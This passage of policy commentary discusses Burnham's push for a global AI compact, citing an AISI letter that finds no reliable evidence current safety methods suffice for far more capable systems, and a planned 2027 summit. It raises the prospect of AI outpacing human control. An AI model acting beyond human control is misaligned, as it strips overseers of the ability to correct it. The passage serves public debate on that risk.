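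The first aim may be the hardest to meet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which AISI told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. If governments took the first aim literally, they might have to stop developers from building such systems until better methods existed, which is roughly what the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. Burnham hopes to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, two months after Amodei's 6-to-12-month warning period ends, though he accepts that the world can't wait until then to act.
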